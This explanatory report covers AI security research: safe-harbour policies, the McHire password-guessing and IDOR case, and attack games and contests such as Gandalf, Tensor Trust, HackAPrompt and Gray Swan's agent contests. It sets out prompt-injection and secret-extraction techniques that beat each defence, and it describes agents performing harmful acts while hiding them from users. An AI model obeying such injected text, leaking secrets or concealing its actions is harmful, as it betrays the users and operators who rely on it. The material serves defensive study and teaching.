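A company that permits testing also sets the limits. It can leave its most embarrassing product out of scope, favour researchers it likes or close the programme. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing somebody at OpenAI makes it easier to get access. Their informal conversations can't prove this, but outsiders can't easily rule it out when a company selects its own testers.

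Company permission is still useful. Hodkasia's report got Meta to fix a flaw that had exposed users' prompts, which helped those users whether or not he counted as independent. But permission does less to ensure that the public will hear about serious faults. For testing to be independent, someone outside the company must be able to approve researchers or judge their good faith, and researchers must be able to publish without the company's consent. A company could agree to these terms in advance, but a voluntary scheme cannot compel one that refuses.

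The wording of disclosure terms matters. Anthropic's policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but it also tells them not to reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company. A researcher would want to know what happens if the company never gives that notice.

### HackerOne's text, clause by clause

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations. On 20 January 2026 it launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise for AI testing that its customers can adopt. The table covers the clauses in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

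| Clause | What the company promises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | To treat good-faith AI research as authorised activity | Only for AI systems that it owns or controls, and only if the researcher reports to it while the programme is active |
| Terms of service | To exempt the research from terms that would interfere with it | "On a limited basis" |
| Legal action | Not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing the system's technical protections | Binds only the company that adopts the text |
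| Claims by others | To make known that the research was in good faith | Only if the researcher asks and the company has the information |
| Good faith | To protect tests for flaws, vulnerabilities and unintended outcomes, if the researcher tries to avoid harm and uses the results mainly for safety | May exclude withholding findings until somebody pays, needless damage, taking sensitive data and building a competing product |
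| Other companies' systems | Nothing | The company can't authorise these tests, and the other companies can still object |

The statement also tells researchers to ask before doing anything doubtful.

The authorisation clause matters because American and British computer-crime laws depend on whether access was authorised. The phrase "unintended outcomes" extends the protection beyond security, so if the shop adopted this text, it would cover a researcher who found that the chatbot gave the wrong returns deadline. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

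But the shop can't waive other people's rights. A prosecutor can still bring a case, and a customer whose address leaked can still complain. The model provider's terms also still apply, and an outsider's jailbreaks reach the provider through the shop's account, so the shop risks having that account suspended.

The statement offers no reward and no right to publish, and it does not promise to restore a suspended account. It therefore provides much of the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted but little of the technical one. In separate guidance, HackerOne advises that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and should not withdraw protection from research already done. Researchers would be safer if the statement itself included those two rules. HackerOne also notes that adopting a safe harbour does not change a programme's scope, so a company can display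 the badge and still exclude the systems that researchers most want to test.

HackerOne sells bounty programmes and AI red teaming, so it has a commercial interest in the framework. HackerOne (2026) offers the framework to its customers and claims that it makes research faster and safer, but the launch statement gives no measurements to support this. The wording is still a sensible starting point, and a company writing its own policy can learn from it without buying anything.

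### The copyright exemption that researchers didn't get

A law could protect researchers from companies that refuse to offer a safe harbour. In the United States, researchers sought an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and the researchers asked for one that would let them study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output from generative AI. They argued that the section deterred such work because it might prohibit them from bypassing a platform's safeguards, including its account checks.

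Opponents replied that the exemption was too broad and might cover Blu-ray players. They also said the researchers had not explained which technical measures they needed to bypass, and that the request came too early in the technology's development. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, supported an exemption. It thought the section didn't apply to most of the proposed research, but that certain prompts might violate it.

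In October 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The head of the Office accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over their own services, which an exemption from section 1201 would not change. A company could still close a researcher's account. An official said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research. The Librarian renewed an existing exemption for good-faith security research in the same round. Both decisions last three years, so researchers can ask again in 2027.

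The refusal weakens the idea that copyright law is the main obstacle and strengthens the argument for dealing with account suspensions directly. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. In Britain, ministers are planning a computer-misuse defence, but the version reported in May 2026 would do little for anyone who tests chatbots.

### McHire: an uninvited test that found real faults

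In June 2025, the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry became curious about McHire, a website where a chatbot called Olivia screens applicants for jobs at McDonald's restaurants. They had seen people on Reddit complain about Olivia's nonsensical answers. Paradox.ai makes the chatbot, and nobody had asked them to test it.

According to ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, the researchers applied for a job and tried prompt injection on the chatbot, Olivia, which failed because Olivia seemed to choose from a list of prepared replies. They then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's staff, entered 123456 as both username and password, and gained administrator access to a test restaurant. To see how the system worked, they applied for a job there. Their application was numbered about 64 million. When they lowered that number by one, the site returned a real applicant's contact details.

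Both faults were in the ordinary software, so a team that tested only Olivia's replies would have found neither. The second is the missing access check from the shop's order lookup, which security specialists call an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

The researchers couldn't find a security contact, so they emailed people more or less at random. They reported the faults to both companies at 5:46 p.m. on 30 June. McDonald's replied within 40 minutes, and the password stopped working within two hours. Paradox.ai confirmed the repair the following evening.

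Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) agrees on the main facts. The company took responsibility, thanked the researchers and admitted that its penetration tests had missed the fault in the software. It said that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, and that the researchers had downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained personal details. It found no sign that anyone else had used the account.

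Carroll and Curry wrote that the faults exposed the personal data of more than 64 million applicants, but Paradox.ai replied that most of the records were chats with no candidate's details attached. The researchers' sample of seven can't settle the disagreement, and Paradox.ai, which could count the records, published no figure. Even if only one record in ten named somebody, more than six million people would have been at risk.

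Paradox.ai also described the incident as limited to one customer. Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords that same June from one of Paradox.ai's developers in Vietnam. At one point the developer had used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords still worked. It had passed two demanding security audits in 2019, and told Krebs that it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards at the time.

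This is about as strong as the case for uninvited testing gets. Audits and paid tests had missed the faults for years, two outsiders, Carroll and Curry, found them in a few hours, and the companies fixed them quickly. But the two also entered an account that wasn't theirs and read applicants' personal details. Guessing a password is much closer to an ordinary break-in than persuading a chatbot to be rude, and they had no promise of protection when they guessed one.

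They could have stopped at the password, which was already a serious fault, but they went on because they had not yet shown any effect on confidential data. Bounty rules encourage this, since eight companies in the study by Piao and colleagues refused reports without a demonstrated impact. If the two had stopped, Paradox.ai might have closed the old account without adding the missing access check. An owner who had invited them could have asked them to report the password first, then let them continue testing on made-up applicants.

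The outcome also depended on who received the report. The British firm Pen Test Partners says that when it reported faults in Eurostar's chatbot, it was told its actions could look like blackmail (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure*, 2025). From these two cases, a researcher can't tell how a company with no published policy on such reports will respond.

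### What the shop should publish

A small company doesn't need a bounty. Rewards bring in more reports, and somebody has to read them all. It does need a page that tells outsiders what they may do, and a security.txt file, a standard text file in which websites say where to report faults. The shop's page could contain these terms:

- **Contact.** An email address that at least two people read, with a promise to reply within two working days.
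- **What anyone may do.** Use their own account and their own orders, ask questions in any wording, and try by hand to get round the shop's rules without completing a false refund. The shop also welcomes reports of wrong answers.
- **What needs a test account.** Anything that could move money or reach another customer, such as a refund attack or an instruction planted in a help-page comment. Researchers can ask for access to the test copy.
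- **What is forbidden.** Looking up other people's orders, automated traffic on the live site, tricking staff, and jailbreaks that seek content the model provider prohibits. The page should link to the provider's own programme for those.
- **Other people's data.** Anyone who comes across it by accident stops, reports it the same day, keeps no copies and does not look for more.
- **The shop's promise.** The shop treats tests within these terms as authorised. It will not sue the tester, report him to the police or close his account, and it waives any website terms that conflict. It makes this promise only for itself.
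- **Passing reports on.** GitHub tells an affected third party about a fault only after that party has agreed not to take legal action against the researcher, and gives out his name only with his written permission. The shop can adopt the same rule for its suppliers.
- **Publication.** The researcher may publish once the shop has repaired the fault, or after 90 days if it has not. Customers' details always stay out.
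- **Reward.** None, apart from public thanks if the researcher wants them. Saying so in advance avoids an argument that one side might later call blackmail.

The director should approve the page, and a lawyer should check the promise. IBM (2025) defines good faith partly by whether a tester tries to avoid harm to individuals, the public and the company. The shop can use a similar standard for cases its list doesn't cover. Before the page goes live, someone should send a made-up report to the address on a Friday evening and see how long a reply takes.

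## How attack games are built

Most people who want to practise attacking a chatbot have no test copy and no signed authorisation. An attack game gives them a target whose owner wants it attacked. In the simplest kind, the organisers put a secret word in a chatbot's system prompt, and players try to get it out. The goal is artificial, but nobody has to judge whether an attack worked, because a player who types in the right word has clearly succeeded.

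The best-known example is Gandalf. It began as an internal contest at Lakera, where one team defended a model that held a password and another attacked it. Lakera opened the game to the public in May 2023. Two years later, more than a million players had sent it over 40 million prompts and guesses, according to Pfister and colleagues.

### Gandalf level by level

Each level has three parts: the system prompt, a check on the player's message and a check on the reply. At level 1, the system prompt contains the password but no instruction to protect it. From level 2 onwards, it also includes an instruction never to reveal the password, and the levels differ only in their checks.

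| Level | Defence | What it checks | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nothing | A plain question |
| 2 | An instruction to keep the password secret | Nothing | A claim to be the administrator, or a wrong guess that the model corrects |
| 3 | A filter on the reply | Whether the reply contains the exact password | The word spelt out with hyphens, or in pig Latin |
| 4 | A second model that reads the message and the reply | Whether the exchange gives the password away | A description of the word, or half of it at a time |
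| 5 | A filter on the message | Whether the message contains "password" or "secret" | An abbreviation, or a question in German |
| 6 | A second model that reads the message | Whether the message asks about the password | A request for songs with the same word in the title |
| 7 | The checks from levels 3, 4 and 6 | The message and the whole exchange | A translation, a phonetic spelling or an acrostic poem |

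At level 2, the model can't distinguish an administrator from someone who merely claims to be one. In Lakera's example, it replies that it has no authority to give out access, then gives the self-declared administrator the password anyway. An instruction can't serve as an access control because it doesn't check who is asking. The shop's consultant exploited the same weakness when she falsely claimed staff approval.

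The filter at level 3 reliably blocks the password as stored, but it misses the same word with hyphens between its letters because that is a different string. A programmer could make the filter ignore hyphens and spaces, but players would then turn to pig Latin, a riddle or a code of their own. Lakera concluded that no such check would cover every encoding.

The second model at level 4 recognises pig Latin, and Lakera calls this level one of the hardest. But the model can misjudge a reply's meaning. When one player asked for a description that didn't mention the password directly, it passed a reply that made the word easy to guess. It also reads only one exchange at a time, so a player can ask for half the password in one message and the rest in the next.

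Levels 5 and 6 check only the player's message, so the plain password can appear in the reply. A player who has just beaten level 4 may find level 5 easier. At level 6, a model replaces the list of forbidden words. It catches the question when it is asked in German, but misses indirect references to the password. Lakera was surprised at how easily people beat this level. Level 7 combines the earlier checks, and Lakera said in 2023 that only 8% of players reached it.

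All seven levels leave the password where the model can read it, because the game is to get the model to reveal it. A real product can usually keep a secret somewhere else, as Gandalf's own scoring does. Players enter their guess in a separate box, and no prompt can make that box accept a wrong word.

### The experiment inside the game

The ordinary game is a poor way to compare defences because players reach level 4 only after level 3, by which time they have had more practice and many of the weaker ones have left. Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran a modified version as a randomised experiment.

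The website randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks. The chatbot either answered questions on any subject, talked only about wizards, or summarised text the player submitted. In the summarising task, the model received the player's message as text to process, much like an indirect injection.

Players first attacked an undefended model, then one with a weak system prompt. They then faced three defences in random order: a check for certain words, a second model that looked for leaks, and a long set of instructions. The last level combined all three. Players could switch to the ordinary game at any time, and they sent about 70% of prompts there even when the website showed everyone the experiment first.

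Lakera published the resulting 279,675 attacks, from about 15,400 players, after removing 33 prompts that contained personal details such as email addresses. The average number of levels players solved per session is a first measure of difficulty.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any subject | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Wizards only | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Summaries only | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

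On all three models, players did worse against a chatbot with a narrower job. The gap was clearest with the weak system prompt. With that prompt on GPT-4o mini, players failed to get the password in 38% of sessions against the general chatbot, 73% against the wizard chatbot and 81% against the summariser.

This is encouraging for a shop whose chatbot only needs to discuss orders and returns, but breadth wasn't the only difference between the tasks. The summariser's prompt also included worked examples of how to handle a text containing a request for the password. The researchers tested honest requests only on the general chatbot, so they don't know how often the narrow ones refused legitimate questions.

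The advantage also disappeared at some later levels. With the word check on GPT-4o mini, 66% of sessions failed on the general chatbot but only 41% on the wizard one. This is probably because fewer players had got past the wizard chatbot's weak prompt, so those who remained were better, and because the check was easy to satisfy. Each message only had to contain the word "wizard".

To study layered defences, the researchers sent the last prompt from each session to each of the three defences separately. They left out the summarising task and any prompt that the weak system prompt already stopped. Of these attacks, 87% were blocked by at least one defence, but only about 15% were blocked by all three. The defences therefore caught different attacks, which is the main argument for using several. But combining them also blocked 38% of the honest requests that the researchers had written to resemble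 attacks.

Pfister and colleagues report that only 2.9% of players who reached the combined level beat it with the general chatbot, and just over 6% with the other two. Elsewhere the paper gives much higher success rates for the same level, up to 42% for one pairing of model and task. The lower figures match the number of players who beat this last level divided by the number who had beaten all the others, so they may count people who stopped before trying it as failures.

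The second model defeated only 15% of sessions when GPT-3.5 was a general chatbot. The same model was both answering and checking, so an attack that worked on it in the first role was likely to work in the second. The examples in the checker's instructions also helped mainly against similar attacks. But when GPT-4 was summarising, the equivalent check defeated 82% of sessions. The researchers had put more work into the long instructions than into the checker, and they warn against using the results to rank types of defence.

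A defence that adapts to a session uses the attacker's failed attempts as evidence. On GPT-3.5, successful players needed about four prompts on average to get past the general chatbot's weak system prompt, and 42 to beat the combined defence. Somebody who needs 42 tries will usually have several messages blocked first, so ending a session after three blocked messages worked very well in the researchers' simulation. But the simulation replayed sessions from a game with no such limit. Players who knew about the limit would have chosen their messages more carefully, so it would probably catch fewer of them.

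Lakera has a commercial interest in the game and its findings. It uses the game to sell red-teaming services, and its explanation of the seven levels includes an advertisement for Lakera Guard, its product for protecting applications. The advice to combine several defences and watch whole sessions also suits a company that sells defences. However, Lakera published the data, so others can check the analysis, and it reported that its own checker had done badly. The data's licence forbids using it to attack systems without their owners' consent.

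### Games in which players defend

In Gandalf, the organisers write every defence. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players write the defences. Each player has an account at an imaginary bank and protects it with an access code and two pieces of text. The game places a visitor's input between the two pieces and sends the combined text to a model. An attacker who gets the model to answer "access granted" steals part of the balance; otherwise, the defender earns a small amount.

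The access code rules out the easiest defence, a chatbot that refuses everybody, because a player can save a defence only if the correct code makes the model grant access. With a code in place, attackers can either override the defender's instructions directly or get the model to repeat them and then log in with the code. The second attack is possible because many players wrote the code into their defence.

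Since players could see the attacks on their own accounts, good methods spread quickly. Most people began by asking for access. Within weeks, many were using a role-play attack that cast the model as a talking door, and later they switched to a rare word that confused GPT-3.5 Turbo. The game collected 563,349 attacks, but only 294,680 were distinct, partly because players reused attacks that worked. Toyer and colleagues released 118,377 defences and all the attacks except a few that broke the game's terms.

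The 2024 contest at the SaTML machine-learning conference had a defence phase followed by an attack phase, as Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. Teams first built defences for a six-character secret, using a system prompt, a filter written in code and a filter that was itself a model. The organisers checked that each defended chatbot could still do ordinary tasks, and accepted 44 of the 72 entries. In the attack phase, teams could practise without limit on copies with random secrets, but had a limited number of scored attempts at the real secret.

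Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, though they succeeded in only 4% of the 137,063 conversations. The three winning defences all planted false secrets in the system prompt. In one winning attack, the attacker extracted the false secrets, told the model to ignore them and continued until the real one appeared. Some defences also scrambled capital letters in the output, so attackers asked the model to describe each character instead. The defenders could not respond to these attacks because their phase was over, so the contest may make defence look harder than it is for a company that monitors its chatbot.

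About 15% of successful attack conversations contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with 6% of unsuccessful ones. This may simply be because skilled teams wrote longer conversations, but the winning attackers also reported using longer conversations deliberately.

Season three of the Secure Code Game, which GitHub's *A free hands-on course on AI security* announced in 2025, has six challenges. In each, the player first gets a model to reveal a secret, then changes the code and the system prompt so that the same attack fails but the program still does its job. The defences include input and output filters and having the model check its own answer. GitHub based the season on HackMerlin, another game about a wizard with a password. GitHub kept its models' default safeguards, whereas HackMerlin's creator had been able to adjust or switch off such safeguards.

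Few attack games let players practise fixing a security hole, which is a different skill from finding one. GitHub's version does, so the shop's web developer would get more from it than from playing ten more levels of the game where players persuade a wizard.

### How points and feedback shape the attacks

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with ten tasks. Each task had a fixed template for an application such as a translator or a story writer, and players could see the entire template, including where their text would go. They had to make the model produce a harmless set phrase or reveal a hidden key. More than 2,800 people took part. They solved nine tasks within days but never solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

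For each task, the organisers calculated the score as

difficulty × (100,000 − length of the prompt in tokens),

and doubled it for attacks on ChatGPT. The paper's own worked example uses 10,000 instead of 100,000, which would make length matter much more. Either way, competitors shortened their prompts before the deadline. They also attacked ChatGPT and a model with its own cash prize far more than the default model. A criminal who wants a refund has no reason to save words, so the winning entries show what the scoring rewarded as well as what works.

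The same contest shows how much a success rate depends on what the organisers count. Players tried 560,161 prompts in a practice area, and 7.7% worked. They submitted 41,596 for scoring, and 83.2% of those worked, because most people submitted only prompts they had already seen succeed.

### From a password to an application

Lakera launched Gandalf: Agent Breaker in August 2025. It replaces the password keeper with ten mock applications, including a travel planner, a shopping assistant and a code reviewer. In the travel planner, the player controls a web page that the model reads and has to get a phishing link into somebody's itinerary. In *Lakera Gandalf*, early-access player anorak001 reports that each attack gets a score from 0 to 100 and that a score of 75 unlocks the next level. A player who scores 40 knows that the attack is partly working, which they couldn't learn from a rejected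 password.

The game doesn't simulate a complete application. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, call each challenge a "threat snapshot", which freezes an AI agent just before one call to its model. It specifies:

- everything the model would normally receive at that moment
- the place where the attacker's text goes
- a rule for scoring the model's output against the attacker's aim

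A single frozen call, or snapshot, is enough to test how the model reacts because it includes everything the model needs. The researchers would represent a longer attack as a chain of snapshots, but they tested only single steps. Each application comes in three versions: one with brief security instructions, one with longer instructions and more ordinary data, and one that adds a judge running on the same model.

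A snapshot leaves out the surrounding software. A model that requests a £120 refund would count as beaten even if the shop's code would then reject the request. Bazinska and colleagues accept this because they want to compare models, and because a model's maker can't know what checks a customer will add.

Researchers collected 194,331 distinct attacks from players and used them to build a test for 34 models. Lakera's *Inside Agent Breaker* describes generating real attack data as one of the game's goals, so people who play for fun are also doing research for the company.

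| Game | Goal | Feedback to the attacker | Role of defence | Realism | Who gets the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Extract a password | The reply and a hint about the defence | Organisers write it | Low | Lakera; the public for the 2024 experiment |
| Tensor Trust | Make a model grant access | The reply | Players write it | Low | The public |
| HackAPrompt | Produce a phrase or reveal a key | The full template and the reply | Organisers write it | Medium: templates modelled on applications | The public |
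| SaTML contest | Extract a secret | Replies, with unlimited practice | Teams write it before the attacks | Medium: prompts with two filters | The public |
| Secure Code Game | Extract a secret, then stop the leak | The code, the system prompt and the reply | Players repair it | Medium: working code, artificial secret | GitHub describes no collection of attacks |
| Agent Breaker | Make an application misbehave | A score from 0 to 100 | Organisers write it at three strengths | Higher: mock applications with tools and documents | Lakera; the public gets a benchmark |

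The genre is still growing. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a game from another security company, offers $100,000 in prizes for manipulating AI agents.

### Two large contests with AI agents

Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for such attacks, has organised two contests that look much more like tests of real products. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier one, in which players attacked agents with simulated tools in 44 settings. One agent had access to medical records, and players tried to get another patient's file. Dziemian and colleagues describe the later contest, which covered only indirect injection.

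| | Contest reported in 2025 | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| What counts as success | The agent breaks a stated policy | The agent does the harmful act and, in most settings, its reply hides this from the user |
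| What the rate divides by | User sessions | Individual attempts |
| Reported success | 5.7% direct, 27.1% indirect | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |

The 27.1% and 8.5% figures measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether agents became much safer between the contests.

In the 2025 report, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The report gives an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by sessions, and there must have been far fewer sessions than attempts. The choice of denominator also changes the rate in the 2026 data, where players could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

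The requirement to hide the attack also lowers the later figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the remaining conditions in roughly half of those cases, for an attack success rate of 8.5%. The earlier contest's rules might have also counted the other half as successes.

The contests also had different models, settings and participants. The later one switched off step-by-step reasoning on most models so that models without it would not be at a disadvantage. An organisation that uses the same models with reasoning on may see different results.

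Comparisons within one contest are safer. In the later contest, each player saw the models under random names, so nobody could target a famous one. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. This supports the finding that Claude Opus 4.5 resisted these attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, a model that joins late may face attacks that players have already perfected on others, which may have raised the rate for OpenAI's o3, according to the 2025 report.

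### What such a contest measures

A contest measures how well a model resists motivated people who get feedback and can keep trying. It is a good way to prove that an attack exists. In the earlier contest, players broke every model in every setting. In the later one, they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 settings that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. For a company choosing a model, these counts may be more useful than the average success rate, since one working attack on its refund tool is enough to cost it money.

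The success rate in a contest doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues gave players the whole conversation up to the attack and the exact action to trigger, which a real attacker would have to guess or discover. They describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who can continue the conversation might do better.

The results also depend heavily on a few skilled people. One template, which told the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 settings and on nine models. All 63 of those successes came from one person, without whom several models would have looked somewhat safer.

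The two reports and Lakera's benchmark all found that a larger or more capable model is not reliably more secure. In the Lakera study, Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning improved security, but in the 2025 contest it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini. The Lakera study replayed a fixed set of attacks, while people in the contest could adapt to each model, which may explain part of the difference.

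The attacks may be the most valuable product of a contest, but their value depends on which model they beat. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

The organisers therefore restrict access to the stronger attacks. AI companies in the later contest received the attacks on their own models and on open models, and the British and American government institutes received everything. The public got only the testing software and the 95 weak attacks on Qwen. Lakera has similarly published 630 entries from its agent benchmark, labelled "weak". Withholding the rest makes sense while the attacks still work, but it means a shop can't download the strongest ones to try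 on its own chatbot.

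## What players learn and what carries over to real products

Suppose the shop's web developer spends an afternoon beating all seven levels of Gandalf. She may enjoy it, feel more confident, learn what prompt injection is, and get better at attacking chatbots. But she could do all of that without learning to build or test a safer product, which is what the shop needs. Most studies of security games and courses measure only one or two of these five outcomes.

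### Enjoyment and confidence

Security teachers used capture-the-flag games long before chatbot versions existed. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses*, Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang (2020) describe two games used as homework in an introductory course in Singapore, on subjects from ciphers to SQL injection. Of the 16 students who answered a survey afterwards, 13 preferred the games to ordinary homework. Two preferred ordinary homework, and one of them felt he had not learned much from the games. Only 37 of the 120 students in the course joined the study, and fewer than half of those answered the survey, so students who disliked the games may be missing from the result.

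Heverin's much smaller study, *Developing AI-Security Self-Efficacy Through Prompt Injection Research in a High School Classroom*, found a very large rise in confidence among 12 girls in his security class at the Baldwin School in Pennsylvania. In autumn 2025 he demonstrated some attacks, and over several weeks the pupils tried their own on a range of language models and recorded what worked. He calls this prompt injection, but much of it was jailbreaking. On what appears to be a five-point scale, the pupils' mean confidence rose from 1.08 to 4.75 for testing an attack successfully and from 1.00 to 4.75 for describing the types of attack that work.

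The lessons probably contributed to a rise that large within weeks. But there was no control group, and almost any lesson on an unfamiliar subject would raise such ratings. Heverin also acknowledges that pupils may have adjusted some of their written reflections to suit their teacher.

The pupils' prompts are better evidence of skill than their ratings. At first the pupils asked directly for malicious code. Later they posed as harmless characters or hid the request among innocent ones. They had clearly learned some techniques, although Heverin doesn't compare their success rates on the same models at the start and the end.

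*Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a tool that plants security flaws in students' own code. In a survey of 71 students, those who used the tool rated their understanding, confidence and ability to fix flaws slightly higher than the comparison group did, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. The only clear benefit was that the students who used the tool felt less confused.

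### Knowledge

Students can learn what prompt injection is without attacking anything. *Thinking Before Prompting* (Nizamani, Donekal Chandrashekar and Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a programming course at Virginia Tech that added material on privacy, ethics and security. Students did readings, talked to a chatbot and wrote about ethical problems. Before and after the course, they answered the question "What are the security concerns around LLMs?" Their later answers mentioned data leaks and malicious use more often, and prompt injection for the first time. The abstract describes no attack game. It also mentions no comparison group, so some students may have picked up the term elsewhere.

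Games can teach too. In *REN-A.I*, Arai, Tejima and colleagues (2024) started from the problem that nobody had established which game designs help people learn about security. They designed a video game about AI security that draws on episodic memory, the memory of events a person has experienced.

A randomised trial of a phishing game gives firmer evidence that security games can teach players. In *Phishing Awareness via Game-Based Learning*, Rahartomo, Ghaleb and Ghafari (2025) randomly divided 28 people into two equal groups. One group could play the game for up to two weeks, and the other received no training. Both then took a ten-question phishing quiz from Google. The players scored 85.7% on average and the others 62.1%, a difference of about 24 percentage points. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be from about 13 to 34 points.

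This trial measured knowledge and confidence separately, and the players' confidence rose by 30%. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the players knew more to begin with. However, the trial compared the game with no training, so a short lecture might have done as well. The players took the quiz soon after the game and took no later test, so nobody knows how much they remembered months afterwards. Recognising a fake email is also a different skill from testing a chatbot.

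Vykopal and colleagues compared students' game scores with their marks on the rest of the course. The correlation was 0.50 when the score included optional bonus challenges and 0.31 when it didn't, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Able or hard-working students probably do better at both, so this doesn't show that the games taught them anything. The scores also did little to separate stronger students from weaker ones. Students had more than three weeks for each game and most hints were free, so the median student got full marks before bonuses.

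The same researchers summarise two earlier studies with more encouraging results. In one, the number of flags students captured closely matched their marks for written answers on the same challenges. A flag can therefore be a reasonable sign that a student understands the challenge she solved, but not that she could solve a different one. In the other, ten students answered surveys before and after a two-week contest, and their practical skills apparently improved.

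Players also need to know why an attack failed. Games usually show immediately whether an attack worked but explain little, which suits experts better than beginners. Only 3 of the 16 students in the Singapore survey rated the hints "much" or "very much" useful.

### Scores that reveal little about skill

At a security contest in Taiwan in 2024, ten teams had seven hours to extract secrets from chatbots. One chatbot was supposed to reveal its secret only if it judged a player's joke funny. S.-W. Chen, K.-L. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hands-On Training Framework for Prompt Injection Exploits in Large Language Models*, report that the platform received 1,126 queries and protected the secret in 88.8% of cases. They present this as support for learning by doing, but the figure measures how well the chatbots resisted. It could be high because the chatbots were strong, the players were weak,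 or good players tried many ideas. The paper does not measure what players knew before or after the contest.

*The Command Paradox* analyses a larger exercise, which S. Anand designed for a data science course at IIT Madras in November 2025. The 785 students each submitted an attack and a defence of no more than 100 characters. A program then ran 732 attacks against 730 defences on a small OpenAI model, and the secret word leaked in 3.3% of the 534,360 encounters.

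The ten defences that never leaked all made the model refuse everything. The exercise included no honest customers, so the scoring rewarded a useless chatbot. Defences that also asked the model to be helpful did worse, and one group of them leaked 8.6% of the time. A shop assistant who learned only from this exercise might conclude that refusing every refund is the safest policy for a refund chatbot.

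Attacks that several students had submitted succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for other attacks. This is as expected, since students have more reason to share attacks that work, but it means that a student could raise her score with an attack she didn't understand. The analysis is also inconsistent on its main theme, that commands fail and politeness works. It first reports that defences full of commands leaked 38% more than others, but its later figures show that they leaked less, 2.5% against 3.9%.

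Copying distorted the scores in Singapore too. Seven solutions to one challenge arrived 9 to 53 seconds after the previous one, although even an expert would have needed at least 75 seconds. Three students later admitted using other people's flags.

AI assistants make this problem worse. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes contests that allow such assistants, where you can't tell from a correct flag how much of the work the person did. The contests therefore require full conversation logs or records of the assistant's actions, and they give no points for a flag if it can't be traced back to how it was found.

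This table shows which of the five outcomes each study measured.

| Study | Enjoyment | Confidence | Knowledge | Skill at attacking | Skill at building or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vykopal and colleagues | Survey of 16 students | No | Course marks | Flags in ordinary security tasks | No |
| Heverin | Some comments | Ratings before and after | Self-rated | Examples of prompts | No |
| *Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* | No | Ratings from two groups | Self-rated | No | Self-rated ability to fix flaws |
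| Nizamani and colleagues | No | No | One question before and after | No | No |
| Rahartomo and colleagues | No | Ratings from players | Quiz for two random groups | No | No |
| *Hands-On Training Framework for Prompt Injection Exploits in Large Language Models* | No | No | No | No | No |
| *The Command Paradox* | No | No | No | One attack, scored once | One defence, scored once |

### What Tensor Trust players did after an attack

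In Tensor Trust, the game with imaginary bank accounts, players can read the full text of every attack on their own account, along with the model's reply and the result. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024 to study what players did next.

The researchers compared different texts for the same player at the same moment. Comparing players with each other would mislead, because active players both receive and send more attacks. For each new attack a player received, the researchers picked up to five others that had circulated in the previous 24 hours among players with similar balances and the same model. The player had never used these other texts and didn't receive them in the following two weeks. The researchers analyzed 245,829 received attacks and recorded which texts the player sent to somebody else within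 a week.

| What happened | Texts that the player then used against others |
|---|---|
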